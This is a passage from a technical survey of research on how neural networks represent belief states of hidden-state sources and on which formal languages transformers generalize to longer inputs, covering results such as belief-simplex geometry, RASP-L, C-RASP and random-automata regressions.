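In the Random-Random-XOR process, different beliefs about the process's current state can lead to the same next-token prediction. The process emits two fair coin flips, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. The first flip doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the observer has to remember it to predict the third symbol. An observer who doesn't know at the start where the cycle begins can pass through 36 different belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

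The same team measured how far apart the transformer's representations of these belief states were. In a linear fit, distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in those measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token predictions accounted for only 31% (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next-token prediction, as the theory of causal states suggests an optimal predictor should.

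This geometry did not appear in any single layer, only when the team joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. They argue that the network can discard some distinctions just before its output, where only the next token matters. But the joined vector also gives the regression more freedom. It has at least 256 numbers, and there are at most 2,046 binary sequences of up to ten symbols, compared with 88,572 sequences for Mess3. The shuffling and held-out controls the team describe were for Mess3. But the fit for Random-Random-XOR also improved as the loss fell, so training must have produced at least part of it.

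Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief-state geometry linearly. Solving the task therefore doesn't require the linear geometry, which is an experimental finding about the solutions that gradient descent reaches.

### How attention bends the ideal geometry

The belief update is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before it. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, works differently. It adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once, and the weights in this sum can't be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the nearest thing to belief updating that one layer of attention can do:

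constrained belief = π + sum over past symbols of (belief given only that symbol − π)

Here π is the belief before any symbols arrive. Each symbol adds the shift in belief it would cause if the observer had seen no other. This shift fades as the hidden state moves on. It is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability that Mess3 moves to one particular other state. For x = 0.15 the multiplier is 0.55, so a symbol from three steps ago counts for about a sixth as much as the newest one.

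Adding separate shifts gives repeated evidence too much weight. Suppose x is 0.15 and each state emits its own symbol with a probability α of 0.6. A long run of As brings the ideal belief in state A to 0.82, but the constrained belief to 0.93. With the settings of the earlier experiment (x = 0.05 and α = 0.85), the sum reaches 1.29 after two As, which is too large to be a probability.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with various settings. Directly after attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the constrained beliefs rather than the ideal ones. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, warped this fractal to closely match the ideal geometry. The attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate, almost regardless of which symbols were in the sequence.

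The theory also predicts how many attention heads a transformer needs. When x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the shift from a symbol changes sign at every step. A single head can't reproduce this because its attention weights are non-negative, but two heads with opposite outputs can. At x = 0.5, transformers with one head captured only part of the geometry and made worse predictions, while those with two heads matched it closely. The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the generator's transition table, so anyone can calculate it without training a network.

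Piotrowski and colleagues did not predict all of this in advance. They noticed the decay in trained models' attention weights, assumed that it implemented the constrained update, and then derived further relations to check. The match is good for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range. For the first two positions in a sequence, the input vectors pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the team could not explain why. Their equations describe the geometry before and after the warping, but not the warping itself.

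### Generators with no finite hidden Markov model

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, and each has its own simplex. The predicted geometry comes from the smallest model, which is unique up to a linear change of coordinates. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tested cases where the smallest model isn't a hidden Markov model.

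A generalized hidden Markov model uses the same update rule but drops the requirement that the entries of b and T(x) are probabilities. The entries can be negative, as long as every sequence of symbols still has a non-negative probability. This can make the model much smaller. For example, no finite hidden Markov model can produce the four-symbol source that Riechers and colleagues call the Bloch Walk, but a generalized model can do so by tracking only a point in a disc. If the point has horizontal position u and vertical position v, symbols 0 and 1 have probabilities of 0.25 + 0.069v and 0.25 − 0.069v, and the probabilities of symbols 2 and 3 depend on u in the same way. An observer who starts at the centre and sees a 0 moves up to v = 0.27.

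The update has the same mathematical form as measurements on a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, hence the "quantum" in the title. The data is ordinary symbols, and the networks run on ordinary computers. Another source, the Moon process, has no finite classical or quantum model, but a three-dimensional generalized model can produce it.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on four sources. They mapped the activations linearly onto the beliefs of the smallest generalized model, and separately onto those of a classical model that remembers only the last three symbols. For the transformers and LSTMs, they compared the angles between the mapped beliefs with the angles between the true beliefs.

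| Source | R² for the smallest model | R² for the three-symbol model |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The regression fitted the smallest model's geometry poorly in untrained networks, so its flexibility doesn't explain the result. During training on the Bloch Walk, the fit to the smallest model improved quickly, while the fit to the three-symbol model stayed poor.

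The experiment does not directly compare the smallest generalized model with the statistical complexity C. The three-symbol model only approximates the source and is a weak alternative. An observer who uses it is certain of the state after three symbols, so many of its beliefs are either identical or at right angles, whereas the true beliefs vary continuously. The generalized model is still preferable to C in principle, because C is a single number and can't specify a shape. The Bloch Walk also has infinitely many causal states, so counting them doesn't give a finite prediction of how many dimensions a network will use. The generalized model predicts two dimensions and the position of every point.

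The Bloch Walk has the same weakness as Mess3, because its next-token probabilities reveal u and v. A source called FRDN is a better test because it has only two symbols, so its next-token probabilities can't reveal the whole three-dimensional belief. Riechers and colleagues report that all four types of network represented the geometry of these beliefs too, although they used the same random seed throughout.

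### Five hidden factors

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* acknowledges that a simplex for natural language, or even for a realistic board game, would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network could represent beliefs in that simplex only in compressed form, perhaps by splitting the source into parts and keeping a separate belief about each.

Suppose a source consists of two independent copies of the two-state source above, and the observer's beliefs are (1/3, 2/3) about the first copy and (1/4, 3/4) about the second. The four combinations of states have probabilities of 1/12, 3/12, 2/12 and 6/12. A joint representation stores these four numbers, which takes three dimensions because they add up to 1. A factored representation stores one number for each copy, which takes two dimensions, and multiplying the separate beliefs recovers all four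 probabilities. The difference grows quickly with the number of factors. For N independent factors with three states each, a joint representation takes 3^N − 1 dimensions and a factored one takes 2N.

Shai and colleagues combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. At each step, each of these five factors emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer receives only the token's number, which doesn't reveal that the token has parts. Each factor's state has three dimensions, so a joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

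Accounting for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The joint representation would need 135 dimensions by the same standard, which makes 135 a fairer comparison than 242, but 11 is still far closer to the factored prediction. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, so it couldn't have held the full joint geometry. A larger model with 480 dimensions had room for it and still used the factored form.

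The theory also predicts that the factors occupy orthogonal (perpendicular) directions. To test this, Shai and colleagues varied one factor at a time and kept the other four fixed. The five factors used a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately and 12 when measured together, so they overlapped only slightly. The separation began in the vectors that represent tokens at the transformer's input. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to record each factor's symbol separately (two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk).

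The factors can depend on one another. In a second experiment, each factor's behaviour depended on the symbols of the factors before it, and the activations again collapsed to about ten dimensions. A factored representation loses no information as long as seeing a token doesn't make the observer's beliefs about different factors depend on one another.

Noise creates such a link. Suppose a genuine token would make an observer certain that two factors are both in state A, while a random token would leave each factor with an independent 1/2 chance of being in A. If the token is equally likely to be genuine or random, the probability that both factors are in A is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625. The probability for each factor on its own is 0.75, so a factored representation, which multiplies these separate beliefs, gives only 0.5625 and loses some information.

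Shai and colleagues replaced up to half of the tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the transformers' activations first settled at around ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though a joint representation would have allowed better predictions. With more noise, the activations later spread into more dimensions, but at 20 per cent noise they still ended close to the factored form. The team interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. Another explanation is that networks learn the few most useful distinctions first. Even without noise, the activations initially shrank to fewer dimensions than the factored form needs and then expanded, so a small number of dimensions early in training does not by itself indicate factoring.

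The preference was weaker in recurrent networks. A network with 32 dimensions matched the transformers, but one with 64 needed about 16 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) trained a small transformer on a similar mixture of three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, with different settings. The beliefs about all five factors were partly recoverable, with an average R² of 0.61, but several factors were visible along the same directions, which seems to conflict with orthogonal factoring. The two findings may be compatible, because Levinson looked for the factors along principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and a principal component can mix orthogonal directions with similar variance.

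The most useful fact for predicting what a network learns from this source was how the source divides into independent parts. The entropies of independent parts add up, so C, where it is finite, is the same whether a predictor stores the parts jointly or separately. C therefore can't be used to predict whether the geometry will have 242 dimensions or 10. The researchers could make the correct forecast because they had built the division into the source.

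### What a linear probe can establish

Most of this evidence comes from linear probes, which are regressions that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The activations could carry traces of recent tokens from which a regression can reconstruct the beliefs, while the network computes its predictions in some other way. A stronger test would be to change the activations to match a different belief and check whether the predictions change as the update rule requires.

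The original Mess3 experiment did not test whether the transformer carries out belief updates. Piotrowski and colleagues came closer by tracing how attention builds the geometry from individual tokens, but only in one-layer models trained on Mess3. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers co-authored all four main studies, which rely heavily on the same few sources.

### Attempts on natural text

Nobody knows the generator of natural text, so researchers have no correct beliefs to compare with a language model's activations. Levinson searched for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, without specifying the hidden states beforehand. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, then sorted 16,384 features into groups and selected 13 groups whose combined activity fitted a triangle or a tetrahedron.

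Such a shape can also appear when each feature covers a different kind of context, so the main test was whether a position inside the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and two of those passed on both. Levinson also assembled groups from randomly chosen features, and none of the three that met the same selection criteria passed. This contrast is weak evidence, because if five passes were distributed at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would fail about 29 per cent of the time.

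Levinson also pushed the activations towards one corner of a shape and checked whether the model's text changed to match. Scores for the random groups ranged from 0.15 to 0.36, overlapping with those of most real groups. The highest score, 0.42, belonged to a group that seems to track grammatical person and also passed the prediction test. But its advantage in prediction held only near the corners, and one of its three corners had no recognizable meaning. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text with known hidden states.

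One way to get a known source is to put it in the prompt. According to Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) showed that a pretrained language model, when given a series of numbers drawn from a bell curve, tracks their mean and variance and adapts when these change. This is evidence that large models represent beliefs about a source. But the source exists only in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the structure of the training data predicts the geometry of activations.

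Jerpelea added a known hidden variable to the training data. Google's Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations at every token along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could calculate the correct beliefs about the active direction because the switching probabilities and Gemma's token probabilities were available. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on about 102 million tokens of this text, without giving it any information about the ring.

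A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs from this transformer with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. But a control transformer, trained on text in which the directions jumped at random instead of following the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore comes from recognizing which direction is active, which doesn't require having learned the ring. The gap of 0.08 between the two transformers disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at the text before each document's first switch, where information about the ring gives no advantage.

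In the transformer trained on the ring, the average activations for the eight directions fitted a circle in the correct order better than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The correct order had no such advantage in the control transformer or in one trained on unmodified text. Jerpelea again used only text from before the first switch, because traces of the previous direction could otherwise have created a ring by themselves. The circle accounted for 38 per cent of the variance among the eight averages and wasn't visible in the first two principal components. Jerpelea attributes this to the small influence of the planted variable, which provided only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence per token.

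## Tests on formal languages: predicting generalization to longer inputs

When researchers know the rule behind a dataset, they can train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones to check whether it has learned the rule. In these experiments, they measure complexity by complexity class, which is a set of problems that a certain kind of machine can solve.

### Sorting tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy

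Delétang and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2022. They used 15 tasks that each turn one string into another, and classified each task by the weakest machine that can do it. They trained networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They scored each network by the share of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths, and counted 90 per cent or more as success. Guessing gives 50 per cent on most tasks and 20 per cent on a few, including bucket sort. For each network design and task, they reported the best score from 10 random starting points, because they wanted to know whether the design can learn the right algorithm at all.

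They compared five designs. A plain recurrent network has only its fixed-size state as memory. Two others add a stack or a tape to it. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that help it hold information over many steps. The transformer's scores are the best from five ways of encoding positions. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Task | Level | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
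|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Parity | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

The plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks but none of the tasks higher in the hierarchy. With a stack, it also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and with a tape, it solved four of the seven context-sensitive ones. Some of the failures have known causes. For example, the number of steps needed to multiply two binary numbers grows with the square of their length, and none of these networks gets that many steps.

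The networks' internal states also matched the theory. On parity, the recurrent network's states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol. On string reversal, the stack network pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them.

The LSTM solved the regular tasks and bucket sort, which a network can do by counting how often each symbol occurs. The transformer solved only bucket sort and even pairs, a task equivalent to checking whether the first and last symbols match.

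Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that the Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the machine that can accept or reject their strings, not by the machine that can turn one string into another. Delétang and colleagues knew of this difference but had no general way to choose a sufficient set of strings outside a language. Butoi and colleagues made many of theirs by changing a few symbols in strings that belong to the language, and trained networks to classify strings from 18 languages. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs generalized perfectly only on regular languages and on majority, a context-free language that asks which of two symbols is more common. The transformer did so on fewer languages than either.

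A test up to length 500 can also miss later failures. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, collect examples of LSTMs that seemed to have learned to count but had not. In one case, LSTMs trained on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100, began to accept wrong strings at n = 256. An LSTM can count exactly in theory, so the language's Chomsky level doesn't explain the failure. In some cases, networks generalized better from less data when Lan and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that also penalizes the length of the network's description. The resulting learner is close to the one in Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem. In other cases the method failed, possibly because the search did not find the best network.

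### Why the hierarchy misorders tasks for transformers

A transformer can access every earlier symbol, so it rarely lacks the memory that the Chomsky hierarchy measures. It does lack sequential steps, because its number of layers is fixed regardless of the input's length.

Attention computes weighted averages, which work well for questions about proportions, such as which symbol is most common, but poorly for a chain of updates in which each one depends on the last.

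Position encodings cause a further problem. Transformers have little information about order without them, but any input longer than those in training introduces unfamiliar encoding values. Delétang and colleagues plotted first-layer activations for string reversal and found that the activations for inputs of length 50 looked much like those for length 40, while those for length 150 looked completely different.

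### Parity step by step

The parity task is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A finite-state automaton needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1. On the string 1101, it starts at even and then moves through odd, even, even and odd, one state per symbol. A recurrent network can do the same for strings of any length with one bit of memory.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't make an unlimited number of switches one after another, but it could count the 1s in parallel. An attention head that gives every position the same weight computes the fraction of symbols that are 1s, which is 3/4 for 1101. Multiplying this by the length, 4, gives a count of 3, and a later part of the network has to classify 3 as odd.

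That decision is the difficult part, because the answer for parity changes with every additional 1, whereas the answer for majority changes only once, when the proportion passes one half. As the proportion rises from 0 to 1, the parity answer switches 40 times at length 40, or once every 0.025, and 500 times at length 500, or once every 0.002. Training on strings of up to 40 symbols doesn't show the network what to output for a count of 41 or more. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) make a similar diagnosis in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. Their transformers did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training.

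Another parallel method is to work out the parity of neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 6 rounds for 40 symbols and 9 for 500. Each doubling of the length requires another round, so any fixed number of layers is too few for long enough inputs.

### Subregular classes and circuit complexity

One way to find a better predictor is to divide the regular languages into smaller groups, called subregular classes. A language is star-free if its smallest automaton never counts in cycles, which excludes parity. It is R-trivial if that automaton never returns to a state it has left. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers can recognize only star-free languages, or only R-trivial ones, under particular assumptions about attention and numerical precision.

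Neither class, star-free or R-trivial, separates the languages that trained transformers generalize on from those they don't. The flip-flop language consists of strings of the symbols a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. It gets its name because each a or b overwrites the state and e leaves it unchanged. The language is star-free and has only two states, but transformers fail to generalize on it. They generalize well on repetitions of ab, which are not R-trivial. With position encodings, they also generalize on strings of a's of even length, which are not star-free.

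Circuit complexity matches parallel computation more closely. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can compute only problems in TC⁰. This limit holds for any setting of the parameters, but it is too loose to predict what training achieves, because parity is in TC⁰.

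### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues use a measure of simplicity suited to transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate a transformer's, and it has no loops. Their restricted version, RASP-L, limits numbers to small integers and lets a program compare positions or shift them by one, but do no other arithmetic on them. For instance, a program can't find the middle of a string by halving its length. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer.

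They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One transformer could solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express this solution.
- The training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits it but fails elsewhere.

The conjecture fitted all seven main tasks. Transformers generalized on counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. They failed on parity, addition, and copying strings with repeats. The training data also mattered. A transformer trained on counting sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all.

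Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to choose changes to the tasks, which is stronger evidence than sorting known successes and failures. They labelled the positions in parity strings and had the transformer write down the running parity after each 1. Most runs then solved strings of length 50 perfectly once the training strings were longer than about 35. For the task of finding the most common symbol, they designed intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a longer RASP-L program, and performance fell. They also describe a case in which the transformer behaved as the RASP-L conjecture implies but did not learn the function of lowest polynomial degree, which is one of the kinds of simplicity other researchers have proposed.

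The conjecture has two weak points. RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so a failure to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, from 2024, also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random parameters initially mixes many computations chaotically and may not find the useful one.

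### C-RASP and what it proves

C-RASP is a more precise programming language built around counting. A program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many earlier positions meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with AND and NOT. To check whether brackets balance, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if there are no marks and the final counts are equal. The same operations can recognize strings of n a's, then n b's, then n c's, which form a context-sensitive language.

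*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of C-RASP. The basic version has no information about position and corresponds to transformers without position encodings. The extended version can also look back a fixed distance or check the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number. It corresponds to transformers with a learned vector for each position.

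Their main theorem is about an idealized learner that, for each n, is given the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit these outputs perfectly, the learner chooses one with a nearly minimal penalty for layers, heads, precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. If the task has an extended C-RASP program, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n. Huang and colleagues don't estimate how large n must be, and the theorem doesn't cover gradient descent or limited samples of training data.

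They also prove that no extended program exists for parity or for the flip-flop problem. For copying arbitrary strings and adding binary numbers, they prove the stronger result that the learner's penalty must grow without limit as the inputs get longer. To show this, they divide an input into halves of N symbols each. If a transformer's penalty stays bounded, the information from the first half that is needed to process the second fits into a number of bits proportional to log N, but copying N random bits requires all N of them.

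Even so, the theorem doesn't strictly rule out generalization to twice the training length on tasks outside the class. Proofs of failure need test lengths that can grow much faster than training lengths.

Huang and colleagues tested these forecasts by training models on inputs of length up to 50 and measuring accuracy on inputs of length 101 to 150. This table shows the eight algorithmic tasks.

| Task | In AC⁰ | Has an extended C-RASP program |
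|---|---|---|
| Majority, two symbols | No | Yes |
| Majority, many symbols | No | Yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | No | Yes |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | Yes |
| Copying with repeats | Yes | No |
| Parity | No | No |
| Binary addition | Yes | No |

Transformers with position encodings generalized on the tasks that have a program and not on the others. Predictions based on AC⁰ would have been right for only three of the eight tasks. Huang and colleagues also tested 17 regular languages, found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers again generalized on the languages with a program and not on the rest. LSTMs perform well across the same 17 languages, so the division is specific to transformers.

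### Making the forecast automatic

Someone still had to find each of those programs or prove that it didn't exist. For regular languages and basic C-RASP, Yang and colleagues replaced this step with an algorithm that takes an automaton and decides whether a basic C-RASP program can recognize its language. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the automaton. Researchers can therefore make the forecast from the language's rule alone, without training a network.

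Their clearest example is a pair of languages that look almost the same. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the other of strings built from ab and aabb. Only the language with bbaa is in C-RASP, and transformers generalized only on that one. The automata show a reason for the difference. In the language with aabb, suppose the automaton has read either the first a of a block or the first three symbols of aabb. In either case, reading ba next takes it to one particular state, and reading baab takes it to another. Each of these strings overwrites the state, as in the flip-flop problem. In the language with bbaa, no symbol takes two different valid states to the same valid state.

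Yang and colleagues studied 125 regular languages, most of them generated systematically. They trained transformers without position encodings on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested how well they tracked the automaton's state on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages in C-RASP and fell quickly on the others. The pattern was the same for a second set of 50 languages, which were more complex and had training strings of up to 200 symbols.

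For each language, Yang and colleagues selected the network settings that did best on the longest strings, and tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five that led to perfect performance at the training lengths. This makes the failures more convincing, because the search favoured success. It also means that an ordinary training run might fail on some languages in the class. Yang and colleagues disagree with Li and Cotterell, who had earlier concluded that transformers generalize only on R-trivial languages. But Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in C-RASP and not R-trivial, and they trained networks to classify whole strings instead of predicting at each step.

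### The golden mean and even processes

The languages of the golden mean process (no two 0s in a row) and the even process (1s only in blocks of even length) are outside basic C-RASP. Yang and colleagues tested transformers on both, using different letters. Transformers without position encodings failed on these and on every other tested language outside basic C-RASP.

With position information, both are in the extended class, but for different reasons. A program for the golden mean process only has to look back one symbol. Huang and colleagues tested transformers with position encodings on a very similar language, strings without three 0s in a row, and they generalized to longer strings.

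C-RASP can't compute a running parity in general, but it can for the even process, where the parity follows from the positions of the 0s. If a sequence starts in state A, an even number of 1s (possibly none) comes before the first 0 and between each 0 and the next. The first 0 is therefore at an odd position, and the 0s after it alternate between even and odd positions. In 110110, for example, the 0s are at positions 3 and 6. A program can count the 0s at odd and even positions separately. The sequence is valid as long as the odd count is equal to the even count or one higher. The two counts also show whether the last 0 was at an odd or even position, and comparing this with the current position gives the parity of the current block of 1s. Transformers with suitable position encodings should therefore generalize on the even process, although neither study tested this.

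Both forecasts change if a symbol that does nothing can appear anywhere in the sequence. To tell whether a 0 is allowed in the golden mean process, a network then has to find the most recent symbol other than the do-nothing one, which is the flip-flop problem. In the even process, a network can no longer use positions to work out the parity of a block, so handling a stretch without 0s becomes an ordinary parity task. The proofs by Huang and colleagues exclude both tasks. The rules are still regular and an automaton needs no more memory than before, so a recurrent network should still succeed.

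### Written reasoning and external tools

A language model can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token gives the model another pass through its layers, and the text serves as memory. Several earlier proofs show that a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine, and so can in principle compute anything computable. These proofs establish that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

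Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, ask which written procedures a transformer can learn from short examples and continue correctly on longer ones. In theory, a procedure for computing parity is one of them. For the string 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. The last token is the answer. To write each token, the model only needs to look up the previous token and compare two counts, and extended C-RASP supports both operations.

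Kraus and colleagues prove that if the set of possible tokens is fixed, any yes-or-no problem with a C-RASP reasoning procedure is in TC⁰. So although written steps can move parity into the range where generalization is expected, they can't do this for problems outside TC⁰. Those probably include evaluating nested logical formulas and tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles, though this depends on an unproved but widely held assumption about circuits.

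The limit disappears if the number of distinct tokens can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give each memory cell its own "signpost" token, so the model can find a cell by name instead of by position. To get a cell's current value, the model would normally have to find the most recent entry, which is the flip-flop problem again. They avoid this by recording changes in the value. If a cell starts at 0 and the record contains more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, its value is now 1. With both techniques, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalize to longer inputs, though this result again assumes an idealized learner.

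Transformers trained from scratch with ordinary written steps did not generalize to longer inputs on parity, logical formulas or shuffles. Adding signposts and records of changes to the steps improved the results. Since a workable procedure for parity exists, the failure on that task shows that generalization depends heavily on the format of the steps. Including signposts and records of changes in prompts also helped three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

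External tools change the computational class by giving the model access to another machine. With an unlimited tape to read and write, even a limited network can serve as the controller of a Turing machine. A model that can run code doesn't have to work out parity itself, because a one-line program can count the 1s in a string of any length. But if the model has to retype the string for the program, it has to copy with repeats, a task outside C-RASP. It can avoid this if the program reads the string from a file.

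Another option is to make the network's depth grow with the input. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for inputs that need more steps. These networks generalized better than standard transformers on tasks such as parity, copying and addition.

### Can scaling "climb" the hierarchy?

Delétang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that much more data and much larger transformers would not be enough to "climb the Chomsky hierarchy", and that this might imply hard limits for scaling laws. Yang and colleagues later found partial support for this when they increased the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 strings per language and transformers still failed on the languages outside C-RASP. Their networks were small, with at most 12 layers, so this is not direct evidence about large language models. They cite *Born a Transformer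 -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) as evidence that C-RASP ultimately limits pretrained language models too.

But the Chomsky hierarchy misranks how hard languages are for transformers. Small transformers already generalize on some context-sensitive languages, and larger ones still have trouble with a two-state flip-flop. Adding layers can also help. Transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognize every regular language, and that depth grows slowly. For example, the pairwise method for parity needs 20 rounds for a million symbols. This result is about what such networks can represent, and Yang and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out which regular languages these networks learn to generalize on.

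The 2022 experiments also tested networks that had to answer without written reasoning or tools. Their failures aren't evidence that a model that reasons in writing or runs code will fail on the same problems. A forecast for such a model has to account for the format of its reasoning and the tools it can use.

We can use a complexity class to predict failure only if it matches the architecture and the way the model produces its answer. On the same parity strings, we would predict that a recurrent network succeeds, a transformer fails, and a transformer that writes down its steps succeeds if the steps have the right form. For transformers without position encodings on regular languages, such predictions are now reliable enough to make before training. They also require knowing the exact rule behind the data, which a sample of natural text doesn't provide.

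## Random automata and altered languages: which properties predict learning difficulty

Complexity classes separate the languages a network should be able to master from those it shouldn't, but they don't explain why one source is somewhat harder to learn than another. To study these differences, researchers generate many sources at random, or alter one body of text in many ways, and compare how well networks learn each one.

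### How a random-automata study works

A probabilistic automaton is a finite-state automaton with a probability for each move. In every state it either stops or emits a symbol and moves on, so it generates strings of varying length. The studies below use deterministic automata, in which the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state.

Researchers first draw the automata at random, including where each move leads and how likely it is. They calculate properties such as the entropy and the average string length exactly from these tables. They then sample strings from each automaton, train networks on them, and subtract the automaton's entropy from each network's loss. What remains is the excess loss, the penalty for wrong probabilities. Finally, they fit a regression:

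excess loss ≈ a + b₁ × (property 1) + b₂ × (property 2) + …

If the properties are standardized, each coefficient b is the change in excess loss when its property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

This design supports stronger claims than testing a few chosen tasks. Parity and string reversal differ in memory, output length and much else, so a network's success on one and failure on the other could have several causes. Among thousands of random automata, the properties occur in many combinations, so a regression can estimate the effect of each. Because researchers know the exact entropy, they can also avoid mistaking noise in the data for a failure to learn. But the regression coefficients are correlations found after training, and they apply only to automata like those in the sample.

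### The rank of the emission matrix

In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) drew 2,100 automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They sampled 20,000 strings from each and trained LSTMs and transformers on them with seven hidden-state sizes, about 15,000 networks of each type.

The researchers were most interested in the rank of the emission matrix. To make a prediction, a network multiplies its hidden state, a vector of numbers, by a matrix to get one score per symbol, then converts the scores into probabilities. An automaton's probabilities can be computed the same way, from a set of scores for each state. The rank is how many numbers per state are needed to reconstruct all the scores.

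Suppose an automaton has three states, and in each state it can emit a, emit b or stop. The probability of each option is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its score.

| State | Score for a | Score for b | Score for stopping | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 16/21, 4/21, 1/21 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so one number per state is enough to describe its row, and the rank is 1. If the scores in state 3 change to (0, 1, 0), its probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. No multiple of (1, 0, −1) gives these probabilities, so the rank rises to 2, although the automaton still has three states.

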